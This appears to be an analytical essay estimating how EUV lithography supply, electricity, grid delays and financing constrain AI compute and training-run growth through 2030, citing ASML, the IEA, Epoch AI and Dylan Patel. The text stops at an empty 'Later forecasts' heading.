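Patel's estimate of wafers per gigawatt may be too high, judging by older chips. The industry sold roughly 12 million H100-equivalents in 2025, if sales were growing 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI's new capacity that year needed about one gigawatt per million H100-equivalents, so at that rate the industry's chips would have needed around 12 gigawatts. They used about 400,000 leading-edge wafers, or 33,000 per gigawatt, which is a little over half of Patel's figure for Rubin. The two figures may not count the same chips, since a Rubin system has many 3 nm chips besides its GPUs. But if Rubin needed only 33,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, a gigawatt would take about 2.6 machines and the limit would be around 270 gigawatts.

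### Will ASML make more machines than Patel expected?

ASML has raised its plans repeatedly since Patel made his estimate. In April it planned at least 60 low-NA machines, the standard type of EUV machine, for 2026 and said it could make at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By July, ASML (2026) expected about 65 in 2026, planned 30% more for 2027, and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* (2026) puts this at 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML could pass Patel's figure for 2030 two years early.

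Investors welcomed the news. Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (2026) quotes an analyst who said lithography constraints were easing. But customers kept raising their forecasts, and in October ASML said that even the two increases together wouldn't fully meet demand (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026).

ASML is now considering a capacity increase of more than 30% for 2028, according to Nordqvist (2026), *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. Some customers have also shown interest in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030. Nordqvist cautions that this interest doesn't amount to orders, and that customers can change their forecasts before ASML delivers the machines.

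ASML could achieve much of the first increase by building each machine faster. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that a machine used to spend about 22 weeks in ASML's clean rooms and that the company wants to cut this to 15 or 16. ASML could then build about 1.4 times as many machines a year in the same space (22 ÷ 15.5). Two 30% increases would multiply output by 1.69, so faster assembly could cover the 2027 increase but only part of the 2028 increase. In July, ASML's managers still thought they could meet demand without new clean rooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

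The next table shows how different assumptions change the limit for 2030. It starts from 275 machines at the end of 2025 and assumes none are retired. Every row except the last uses Patel's 3.5 machines per gigawatt.

| Case | EUV machines | If AI takes all | If AI takes half | If AI takes a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 700 | 200 GW | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| Same, without 2030's deliveries | 600 | 170 GW | 85 GW | 43 GW |
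| ASML makes 110 a year from 2028 | 755 | 215 GW | 110 GW | 55 GW |
| ASML's output grows 30% a year to 2030 | 865 | 245 GW | 125 GW | 60 GW |
| Same, and machines are 25% faster | 865 | 310 GW | 155 GW | 75 GW |

The second row matters because a machine delivered in 2030 will process few wafers that year. ASML takes each machine apart, flies the pieces to the customer, and spends months reassembling and testing it. Correcting for this delay would also take about 30 to 65 gigawatts off the lower three rows if AI used all the wafers.

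The number of AI chips depends most on the share of machines used to make them. Raising that share from a quarter to half doubles the number of AI chips, while the most optimistic assumptions about ASML and machine speed increase the number by only about 55%.

### Growth after AI has most of the wafers

By Patel's figures, there will be about 345 EUV machines at the end of 2026. An increase to 700 by the end of 2030 would mean growth of about 19% a year. The total would grow by 22% a year if ASML makes 110 machines a year from 2028, and by 26% if ASML's output keeps growing by 30% a year. The total grows slowly because the machines last a long time, so each year's deliveries are small compared with the number already in use.

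AI chips have grown much faster than this by taking wafers from other products. To estimate how long that can continue, suppose the supply of compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. AI 2027's forecast has computing power per area of silicon improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, so AI would need 1.85 times as many wafers each year (2.5 ÷ 1.35). If the output of leading-edge wafers grows as fast as the number of EUV machines, AI's share would be:

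| Year | Machines grow 19% a year | Machines grow 26% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12% | 12% |
| 2026 | 19% | 18% |
| 2027 | 29% | 26% |
| 2028 | 45% | 38% |
| 2029 | 70% | 56% |
| 2030 | 110% | 82% |

Patel's estimate of new data centre capacity gives a similar share for 2026. He expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts that year. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that would take 70 machines, or a fifth of the total.

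Other industries wouldn't lose much at first. In the slower case, they would still get slightly more wafers in 2028 than in 2025, because total production is growing. In 2029 they would get about a third fewer, and in 2030 there wouldn't be enough wafers for AI even if none were used for phone chips.

Once AI's share of leading-edge wafers stops rising, the supply of AI compute can grow only as fast as wafer output multiplied by computing power per wafer. Wafer output grows 1.19 times a year and computing power per wafer 1.35 times, so compute would grow about 1.6 times a year, compared with 2.5 now. Faster expansion by ASML would raise that to 1.7. Until about 2029, a shortage of EUV machines therefore probably won't stop AI compute from growing at close to its recent pace, though a shortage of memory or factories might. After that, growth has to slow unless chips start improving much faster.

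The shortage would affect chipmakers earlier if they couldn't get machines when their factories were ready. ASML already expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, about a year before Patel's date. Some of that demand may come from customers who order early because they fear a shortage, as TSMC's customers do.

### Ways to get more from the machines

Chipmakers can upgrade the machines they already have. Nordqvist reports that ASML's sales of services and upgrades reached €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026. New machines are getting faster too. MarketBeat's summary gives 260 wafers an hour for the next model, the NXE:3800F, and around 330 by 2031 with a more powerful light source.

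Going from 220 to 330 in six years is an improvement of about 7% a year. If the average machine in use improved that fast and ASML's output also grew by 30% a year, the supply of compute could still grow about 1.8-fold a year (1.26 × 1.07 × 1.35) once most wafers were already going to AI chips. New process nodes could cancel some of the gain. If a 2 nm wafer needed 25 EUV exposures instead of 20, for example, a machine would need to be 25% faster to finish the same number of wafers.

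ASML's newer "High NA" machines print finer lines, so one exposure can replace two or more on the densest layers. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel has begun using them in volume production for some layers of its 18A process, with yields matching those of the standard machines. But in July, Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says* put global shipments in the low single digits.

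Factories can also replace some EUV layers with several passes on older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV, so a single exposure can't print the finest patterns. The factory splits a dense pattern between two or more masks and prints them one after another, slightly offset. Each extra pass adds etching and cleaning, and another chance to misplace the lines.

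This method, called multi-patterning, could usefully reduce the number of EUV exposures. If TSMC moved four of the 20 EUV layers on a 3 nm wafer to DUV, a gigawatt of Rubin chips would need 220,000 fewer EUV exposures, a reduction of 11%. DUV machines are also easier to get. ASML can make about 130 of the most advanced type in 2026, and by Morningstar's figures that could rise to 220 by 2028. Chip companies could go further and make new AI chips on 7 nm, but those chips would be much weaker.

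Each of these methods gives chipmakers a modest gain, but often lowers yields or adds work per wafer. Together they might delay the slowdown by a year or two, but none would bring back growth of 2.5 times a year.

### How much depends on Taiwan?

TSMC makes most of its leading-edge logic in Taiwan. If a war or blockade stopped production there, Patel thinks Intel and Samsung could make perhaps 10 to 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year by the end of the decade, instead of hundreds. That would be no more than he expects the United States alone to install in 2026. Existing chips would keep running, but companies could add very few new ones.

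Evacuating TSMC's engineers from Taiwan would preserve their knowledge, but they would still need years to rebuild the factories elsewhere. Moving the EUV machines isn't practical, because each one fills several planes. Patel also points out that lithography machines contain chips from Taiwan, so losing the island would make it harder to build replacement machines. These chips aren't especially advanced, though, and other factories could probably supply some of them.

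Recent equipment orders are less concentrated in Taiwan than chip production is. Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* (2026) gives the regional shares of ASML's system sales in the first quarter of 2026:

| Region | Share of system sales |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 45% |
| Taiwan | 23% |
| China | 19% |
| United States | 12% |

These shares include older DUV machines and cover only one quarter, which may be unusual. Memory makers bought 51% of the equipment, which helps explain South Korea's large share. So the figures don't show that logic production is leaving Taiwan quickly.

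Some leading-edge production is moving to the United States. TSMC is expanding in Arizona, Intel has qualified its High NA layers in Oregon, and Samsung will make chips in Texas for Elon Musk's robots. Nvidia has also given Samsung a new AI chip to make, although TSMC still makes all of Nvidia's main GPUs. Musk plans a chip factory of his own in Texas, called Terafab, and Reuters reports that ASML has included Terafab's likely orders in its plans for 2027 and 2028. Terafab would make the supply of chips safer, but it would add little to the total while EUV machines are scarce, because it would compete with TSMC for them.

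### What can China make without EUV?

China has no EUV machines in production, and ASML doesn't sell it any. Its factories use ASML's DUV machines to make 7 nm chips by multi-patterning. Webull's summary of ASML's July call puts China at about 20% of ASML's expected 2026 sales, or nearly €9 billion on the latest forecast, and links the demand to mainstream chips.

Chinese companies are far behind in total computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. One data centre is a poor measure of a whole country, but Huawei's small share of world chip sales in 2025 also suggests that Chinese companies are far behind.

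China is trying to replace foreign equipment, though some of its toolmakers still buy lenses and stages from Japan. Patel is confident that China will be able to make DUV machines entirely from its own parts by 2030. He thinks it might build around 100 a year, but calls that number "a shot in the dark". More DUV machines would let China make more 7 nm chips, but these chips need extra passes through the machine, so each machine finishes fewer wafers.

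Chinese EUV machines will take longer. Patel expects some to work by 2030 but doesn't think China will be able to make many. ASML had working EUV machines in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to get them into mass production. If Chinese engineers reach the same stage in 2030 and take as long, they will have EUV factories running at scale between 2035 and 2037. They might be faster because they know the method works, which ASML didn't at first. Patel thinks China could catch up by then if AI develops slowly, but he considers any forecast for 2035 very uncertain.

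## Will electricity or money run short before chips do?

If chipmakers used all the world's EUV machines for AI, they might make 200 gigawatts' worth of AI chips a year by 2030. Buyers would still need electricity to run the chips and money to buy them. In 2026, slow grid connections were already delaying data centres, and by November many investors doubted that the spending would pay off.

### How much electricity will AI need?

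The largest training run of 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, according to a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the US power industry's research institute. They divided the growth in training compute by the growth in energy efficiency and in the length of training runs. For example, if compute grows 4.5 times a year, efficiency 1.4 times and length 1.15 times, power grows 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8 times a year. Power had actually been growing 2.2 times a year. They also considered more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide plausible by 2030.

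The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, forecasts electricity use for data centres of all kinds. Its November 2026 outlook projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under current policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the increase equals about 59 gigawatts running all year. According to O'Sullivan's *Data centers and AI* (2026), the outlook's figure for new capacity is 120 gigawatts, more than three quarters of it for AI. The 59 and 120 gigawatt figures are consistent if new sites use about half their capacity on average.

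These projections imply that compute will grow much more slowly than it has so far. Earlier in 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that AI-focused data centres would triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, or about 25% a year. If chips keep doing about 32% more work per watt each year, compute would grow about 1.6 times a year (1.25 × 1.32), compared with 2.5 times for recent chip sales. Yet the agency also found, using satellite tracking, that the capacity of large AI sites had more than tripled in 18 months, which means it at least doubled each year.

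The IEA expects a sharp slowdown partly because of electricity, but it also cites the shortage of high-bandwidth memory as a reason to doubt faster growth. We therefore can't use its forecast to estimate how many chips the world could power if chipmakers managed to produce more.

### Grid delays

A new data centre can be ready years before its grid connection. The table uses the IEA's building times as O'Sullivan reports them and Patel's estimates from March 2026.

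| Project | Typical time | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 2 to 3 years (8 months at the fastest) | IEA (Patel) |
| Gas turbine, from deposit to delivery | 2 to 3 years | Patel |
| Memory factory | about 2 years | Patel |
| Leading-edge logic factory | 2 to 3 years | Patel |
| High-voltage line or substation | roughly 4 to 6 years | IEA |

The turbine figure comes from Patel's remark that Google was already paying deposits in 2026 for turbines due in 2028 and 2029. A power plant takes longer, since the owner also has to install and connect the turbine. Patel's interviewer mentioned that Elon Musk had found lead times beyond 2030 for the blades of one type of turbine.

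A grid line that a utility starts in early 2027 might therefore open between 2031 and 2033, later than a chip factory started on the same day. In *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, Morales (2026) concludes from the IEA's outlook that power grids, not AI chips, are the bottleneck. The IEA counts 93 large AI sites under construction that together will need about 50 gigawatts, as much as Great Britain uses at its peak. According to Jiemian's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), if companies built everything they have planned, data centres in some of the main markets would need more power than the whole local grid now supplies at its peak.

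Companies will build less than they plan, though. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects were waiting for grid connections worldwide, including solar farms and batteries as well as data centres. The agency thinks better use of existing lines and more flexible connections could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects fairly soon.

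### Can data centres make their own power?

Patel doesn't expect electricity to limit AI in the United States for long, because data centre owners can generate it on site. Only three companies make the turbines for combined-cycle gas plants, the most efficient kind, and his interviewer put their output at about 60 gigawatts a year for all customers. But owners can use converted aircraft engines, ship engines, truck-style piston engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries instead. Patel tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment alone and counts hundreds of gigawatts of data centre orders. He expects about half of new data centre capacity to have its own power supply by the end of the decade.

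On-site power costs more than grid power, but the owners of AI chips can afford it. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks data centres could pay up to $3,500. He estimates that doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to only $1.50 an hour.

The IEA is much less optimistic and expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power for data centres by 2030. It calculates that owners of sites without a grid connection must install 30 to 70% more capacity than they use, because they need spare generators for breakdowns and sudden changes in load. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that buying more of them is faster than waiting for a grid connection. Its satellite images showed that only about a fifth of planned on-site gas projects in the United States had started clearing land or building.

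Those extra generators wouldn't make on-site power unaffordable. At $3,500 per kilowatt and 70% extra capacity, each gigawatt of demand would need about $6 billion of equipment, or 12% of the roughly $50 billion that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs. Patel and the IEA disagree mainly about how soon the generators can start running. Patel counts orders, which customers can cancel or place twice, whereas the IEA checks for construction. However, a project that isn't under construction in 2026 could still open by 2030, and the IEA's range leaves out solar power and batteries. The IEA's doubts about turbines also apply less to engines, which come from many more factories.

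BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) supports part of each argument. It finds that grid delays are holding up projects in the United States and Europe, and that developers are responding by planning their own gas plants. Many developers intend these plants to be temporary, but BloombergNEF warns that they may keep running for years because they will be cheap to operate once built.

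Patel also sees a lot of unused capacity in the US grid. Utilities build enough to meet demand on the hottest days, when it can be 10 to 20% above average. If batteries or rarely used gas plants covered those peaks, up to 200 of the grid's roughly 1,000 gigawatts could serve data centres. Patel admits the regulation would be difficult. BloombergNEF agrees that data centres can connect sooner if they accept occasional cuts in supply, but it found no evidence yet that Texas's new process for studying connection requests in batches was helping.

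Labour may be as hard to find as equipment. Construction of a 1.2-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people at its peak. At that ratio, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 workers, and the United States has only about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint" and expects companies to need less of it by importing large prefabricated sections from Asia.

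### Spending has overtaken cash flow

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before.

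Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending. The quarterly figures below come from Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) and the annual plans from Fitzgerald.

| Company | Capital spending, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Planned spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $79 billion | –$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | –$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
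| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | –$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

(Amazon's quarterly spending is Fitzgerald's total minus the other three companies' spending.) Together, the four companies spent about $26 billion more than their operations brought in. AI wasn't the only cause, since Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up a stock of TPUs to sell. But the rating agency S&P expects the six largest builders, which also include Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

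The four companies' spending grew 1.84-fold in a year, close to the 1.9-fold growth needed to keep buying 2.5 times as much computing power each year. Yicai reports that the industry expects their total to reach $1.3 trillion in 2027, another 1.8-fold increase. In October, Bank of America forecast slower growth. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* gives the bank's forecast for all data centre spending as $1 trillion in 2026 and $2.1 trillion in 2028, which is 1.45-fold growth a year. That is enough for computing power to grow about 1.9-fold a year.

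Patel points out that 2026 budgets include spending for later years, such as construction for 2027 and the turbine deposits. Microsoft also cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered data centre capacity late, so at least one large buyer had more money than it could spend on time.

### How lenders paid for Anthropic's expansion

Companies borrow when they can't pay from their own cash. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. Anthropic had announced the expansion in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

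Most of the debt, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, along with Blackstone and several global banks, lend the money to a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys the TPU racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the lease payments to repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the amount they have lent stays roughly in line with the equipment they could seize.

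The debt has three parts, which carry different risks:

| Part | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it must then cover what A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Broadcom accepts this risk because it earns money on every TPU. B lenders are repaid after the others, so they depend on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the racks. The 2.75-point difference between the A2 and B interest rates is worth $660 million a year on the A2 debt. That is the most Broadcom's guarantee could be saving on A2, because A2 lenders also benefit from being repaid before B lenders.

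Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Separate project companies borrow the money, build the sites and rent them to Fluidstack, a cloud company that rents them on to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with this backing, the debt at one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, pays 7.75% interest, which the study attributes partly to the risk of construction delays.

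According to one analysis, financing is unlikely to limit frontier AI in the near term. Lenders arranged much of the debt before Anthropic's revenue jumped to more than $47 billion in May, and some accepted the risk without a guarantee. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same financing structure for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. If the first loans perform well, later ones should be easier to arrange.

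The guarantees will be harder to repeat at that scale. On the same terms per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts of TPUs would need about $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to guarantee nearly $600 billion of it. Its exposure would shrink as the labs made their payments, but few companies could credibly promise even half that amount. The risks are also linked, because if demand for AI fell, Anthropic might miss payments just as the racks lost value and Broadcom's own profits dropped.

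### The sell-off of late 2026

Investors grew more pessimistic soon after the study came out. On 29 October, Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12%, their largest one-day drop ever, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. Chip companies did worse, and an index of their shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to slightly below its level after the November drop.

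According to Reuters, investors worried about financing, about returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' gains in the US midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares and can make lenders more careful about new loans, though they don't cancel loans already agreed. Earlier in the year, the IEA had warned that data centres had become too expensive for companies to fund alone and that growth would depend on market sentiment.

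A similar scare limited OpenAI in late 2025. Patel says that suppliers refused to sign new contracts with it for about four months because they doubted it could pay, and shares in its partners Oracle and CoreWeave fell. OpenAI then raised $110 billion, and the suppliers came back. The scare of late 2026 could pass the same way, but the sums needed are now much larger.

### Which limit comes first?

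Several figures support a cost of about $50 billion a gigawatt. The debt in the Anthropic study is about $45 billion a gigawatt, excluding the developers' own money. Patel's interviewer put rent at $10 billion to $13 billion a year for a gigawatt, so a five-year lease would bring in $50 billion to $65 billion. The IEA's forecast of $4 trillion for 120 gigawatts by 2030 implies only $33 billion a gigawatt, but it includes ordinary data centres, which have cheaper equipment.

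World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. The last column below is a judgement based on the evidence so far.

| Capacity added per year | Cost | Share of world output | Limit probably met first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GW | $1 trillion | 0.8% | memory |
| 50 GW | $2.5 trillion | 2% | memory until about 2028, then electricity |
| 200 GW | $10 trillion | 8% | money |

Twenty gigawatts is close to what Patel expected the United States to add in 2026, and its cost matches Bank of America's figure for that year. Lenders and power companies could support that much, although some sites opened late.

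At 50 gigawatts a year, memory would run short first unless new factories opened. The three big memory makers might be able to produce about 450,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 170,000 memory wafers. If nearly all of those are HBM, the industry could make enough memory for about 32 gigawatts of chips a year. New factories should raise that limit from 2028.

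Electricity would then be the harder problem. The IEA's 120 gigawatts by 2030 averages only 24 a year. If half of the 50 gigawatts came with its own power, owners would need 39 to 55 gigawatts of generators a year to cover cooling, power-conversion losses and the spare capacity the IEA assumes. That is most of what the three large turbine makers now produce for all customers, so owners would have to rely heavily on engines, fuel cells and batteries. Money would also be tight. $2.5 trillion is more than three times the four largest companies' 2026 budgets, though only a little above Bank of America's forecast for 2028.

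Adding 200 gigawatts of AI capacity a year would cost buyers $10 trillion annually, about a third of what the world now invests in everything from houses to roads. Renting that capacity would add $2 trillion to $2.6 trillion to their yearly costs, and the next year's chips would add as much again. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of around $90 billion in mid-2026. Unless AI made the world economy much larger, buyers would run out of money long before the EUV machines were fully used.

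However, the price per gigawatt could fall. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon spent about $52 billion on components for chips that needed very roughly 12 gigawatts, or just over $4 billion a gigawatt. Much of the remaining cost is profit for chip designers and their suppliers. They would probably accept smaller margins if buyers ran short of money before they ran short of chips, so $10 trillion is too high an estimate for a market with plenty of chips.

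### How doubts about money reduce chip supply

A chip factory earns nothing for its first two or three years, so its owner has to decide whether to build it based on a guess about future demand. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion and will earn $30 billion over its life if demand is strong, but only $5 billion if it is weak. If the chance of strong demand is *p*, building pays off on average when

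$30p + 5(1 - p) > 20$

which means *p* must be above 60%. A company that sees a 55% chance of strong demand won't build, even though it thinks the factory will probably be needed.

Customers can change that decision by sharing the risk. If they sign contracts that guarantee the factory $12 billion even when demand is weak, the company needs only a 44% chance of strong demand. The memory makers' long-term contracts work this way. Patel suggests an outsider could do something similar for lithography by paying ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten EUV machines two years later, but doubts that ASML would agree. People who foresaw the power shortage reserved gas turbines in much the same way.

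Such contracts protect suppliers only if the customers who sign them can pay. If a sell-off makes suppliers doubt that AI companies can, they may value a $12 billion guarantee at only $8 billion, and would then need a 55% chance of strong demand before they build. After their losses in 2023, the memory makers similarly chose not to build factories that would have been producing by 2026. If the doubts of late 2026 lead suppliers to postpone factories, the shortage would appear in 2029 or 2030, even if investors regain confidence within months.

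## Can training runs keep growing at the recent pace until 2030?

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, roughly in line with growth of four times a year. Chip supply has since grown faster than the study assumed, but the labs use a smaller share of it. A run of that size around 2030 still looks possible, though it could tie up most of one lab's chips for months.

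### The four limits

Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that power, chips, data and latency would each allow by 2030. It gave each estimate as a range, with an 80% chance that the true value would fall within it.

| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
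| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | (a limit on speed) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

It expected power to run short first and chips second. Data was the most uncertain.

The data estimate uses a rule called Chinchilla scaling, which recommends about 20 training tokens for each parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so for *N* parameters and *D* tokens

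$C = 6ND = 0.3D^2$

where *C* is the compute in FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would therefore need about 820 trillion tokens and a model with 41 trillion parameters. The study put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens and thought that images, audio and video might triple the supply.

Labs can also train on data that models generate. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose reasoning training started from tens of millions of tokens written by people and produced trillions more. Generating data also uses compute. In 2024, Epoch AI guessed that it might double the compute needed for a run.

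Latency matters because a model learns in steps. It processes a batch of tokens, adjusts its parameters and only then starts on the next batch. Adding chips lets a lab process larger batches, but beyond a certain size, increasing the batch adds little to what the model learns per step. At 60 million tokens a batch, 820 trillion tokens take about 14 million steps. If the model has 300 layers and each adds at least 400 microseconds per step (the study's figure for a very large cluster), a step takes at least 0.12 seconds. The whole run then takes at least 19 days, however many chips the lab has. This minimum is well below the length of a 100-day run.

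Moving data between chips and memory may impose a tighter limit. According to Longterm Wiki's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training*, a summary of another paper from the same organisation, runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP become inefficient on current hardware. Chips would spend more time moving data than calculating. If the largest runs grow fourfold each year, they will pass that size in early 2028. Inefficient runs are still possible, and larger groups of tightly linked chips, such as Nvidia's racks of 72, should raise the limit.

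### Where the 100 million chips came from

The study uses the figure of 100 million H100-equivalents in two ways. It is the number the world would have to make for one lab, with a fifth of them, to train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It is also the median forecast of how many one lab could devote to a single run, which would be enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Epoch AI assumed in its forecast that production of GPU dies would grow by 30 to 100% a year, in line with plans for packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and that performance per chip would rise 44% a year. If die production grows 61% a year, the middle of that range, the compute sold grows by a factor of 2.3 each year (1.61 × 1.44). Starting from sales of 2 million H100s in 2024, cumulative sales would reach about 235 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2030 and 550 million by the end of that year.

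The study guessed that the best-equipped company would own a third of the world's AI chips and use 80% of them for training, or 26% of the total. That gives 60 million chips at the start of 2030 and 140 million at the end, on either side of the study's median. (This is a simplified version of the calculation, which drew each input from a range.)

Supply has exceeded that. The study cited a TSMC plan to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, to about 87,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. Recent estimates are around 130,000. The simplified calculation gives at most 10 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including older chips, but the industry had sold about 20 million by then. Part of that gap arises because the calculation's starting figure of 2 million counts only Nvidia's H100s.

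A lab with 26% of the world's compute would have 100 million if the world total were 385 million. The total would have to grow 2.1 times a year to get there from 20 million by the start of 2030. The table gives two possible paths. In the slower one, annual sales grow 2.5 times in 2026, 2.0 times in 2027 and 1.7 times in 2028, which is roughly what TSMC's packaging plans allow. After that, they grow 1.6 times a year.

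| World total (H100-equivalents) | Grows 2.5 times a year | Slower path |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 20 million |
| End of 2027 | 125 million | 110 million |
| End of 2029 | 780 million | 375 million |
| End of 2030 | 1.95 billion | 640 million |

Even the slower path nearly reaches 385 million on time. The 26% assumption now looks wrong. At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably used more compute than any other lab, but it had only about 11% of the chips in operation and used about half of those for inference.

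### How many chips would the run need?

The number of chips a run needs is

chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP/s per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds)

An H100 running at 40% of its peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does 6.9 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would therefore need about 29 million H100-equivalents to finish in that time. Spreading the same run over six months would reduce the number to 16 million, the figure in the 2024 study, and nine months would reduce it to about 11 million.

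The next table starts from Grok 4, the largest known run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. It shows the chips needed for a 100-day run as a share of each of the two world totals above.

| Growth per year | Run at the start of 2030 | Chips needed | Share of world total | Reaches 2 × 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4.5 million | about 1% | early 2032 |
| 4 times | 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 37 million | 5–10% | late 2029 |
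| 5 times | 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 101 million | 13–27% | spring 2029 |

If training runs grew fourfold each year until 2030, most of the world's chips would still be free for other work. Fivefold growth would be much harder to sustain, because a single run would need about 500 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, nearly 80% of the world's total if chip supply follows the slower path.

These shares could be too low. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a frontier run occupies about 2.5% of installed compute while it lasts, but by the formula above, Grok 4 would have needed only about 0.6% of the chips sold by mid-2025. The formula may give a lower figure because real runs are shorter than 100 days or get less than 40% of peak speed, either of which would mean they need more chips. If the share was 2.5% in 2025 and runs grow fourfold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, the share would reach 26%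 by 2030. If runs grow fivefold a year, it would reach 80%.

Labs have also been training for longer, which gives them more compute from the same chips. According to Epoch AI, run lengths have grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020 and will reach about nine months by around 2027 if that continues. Runs longer than that make little economic sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that compute for frontier models has grown 4.8 times a year. If run lengths had stayed the same, compute would have grown about 3.4 times a year (4.8 ÷ 1.4). Growth in run length may already be close to its limit, since Epoch AI mentions reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months.

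So far, the hardware is keeping up with growth of nearly four times a year. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, compares the chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with those due at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The total speed of the chips at each site rose about 160-fold over that period, or 3.55 times a year. The essay estimates that Abilene could support a training run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the size that runs would reach by the end of 2026 if they grew four times a year from Grok 4.

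### Later forecasts

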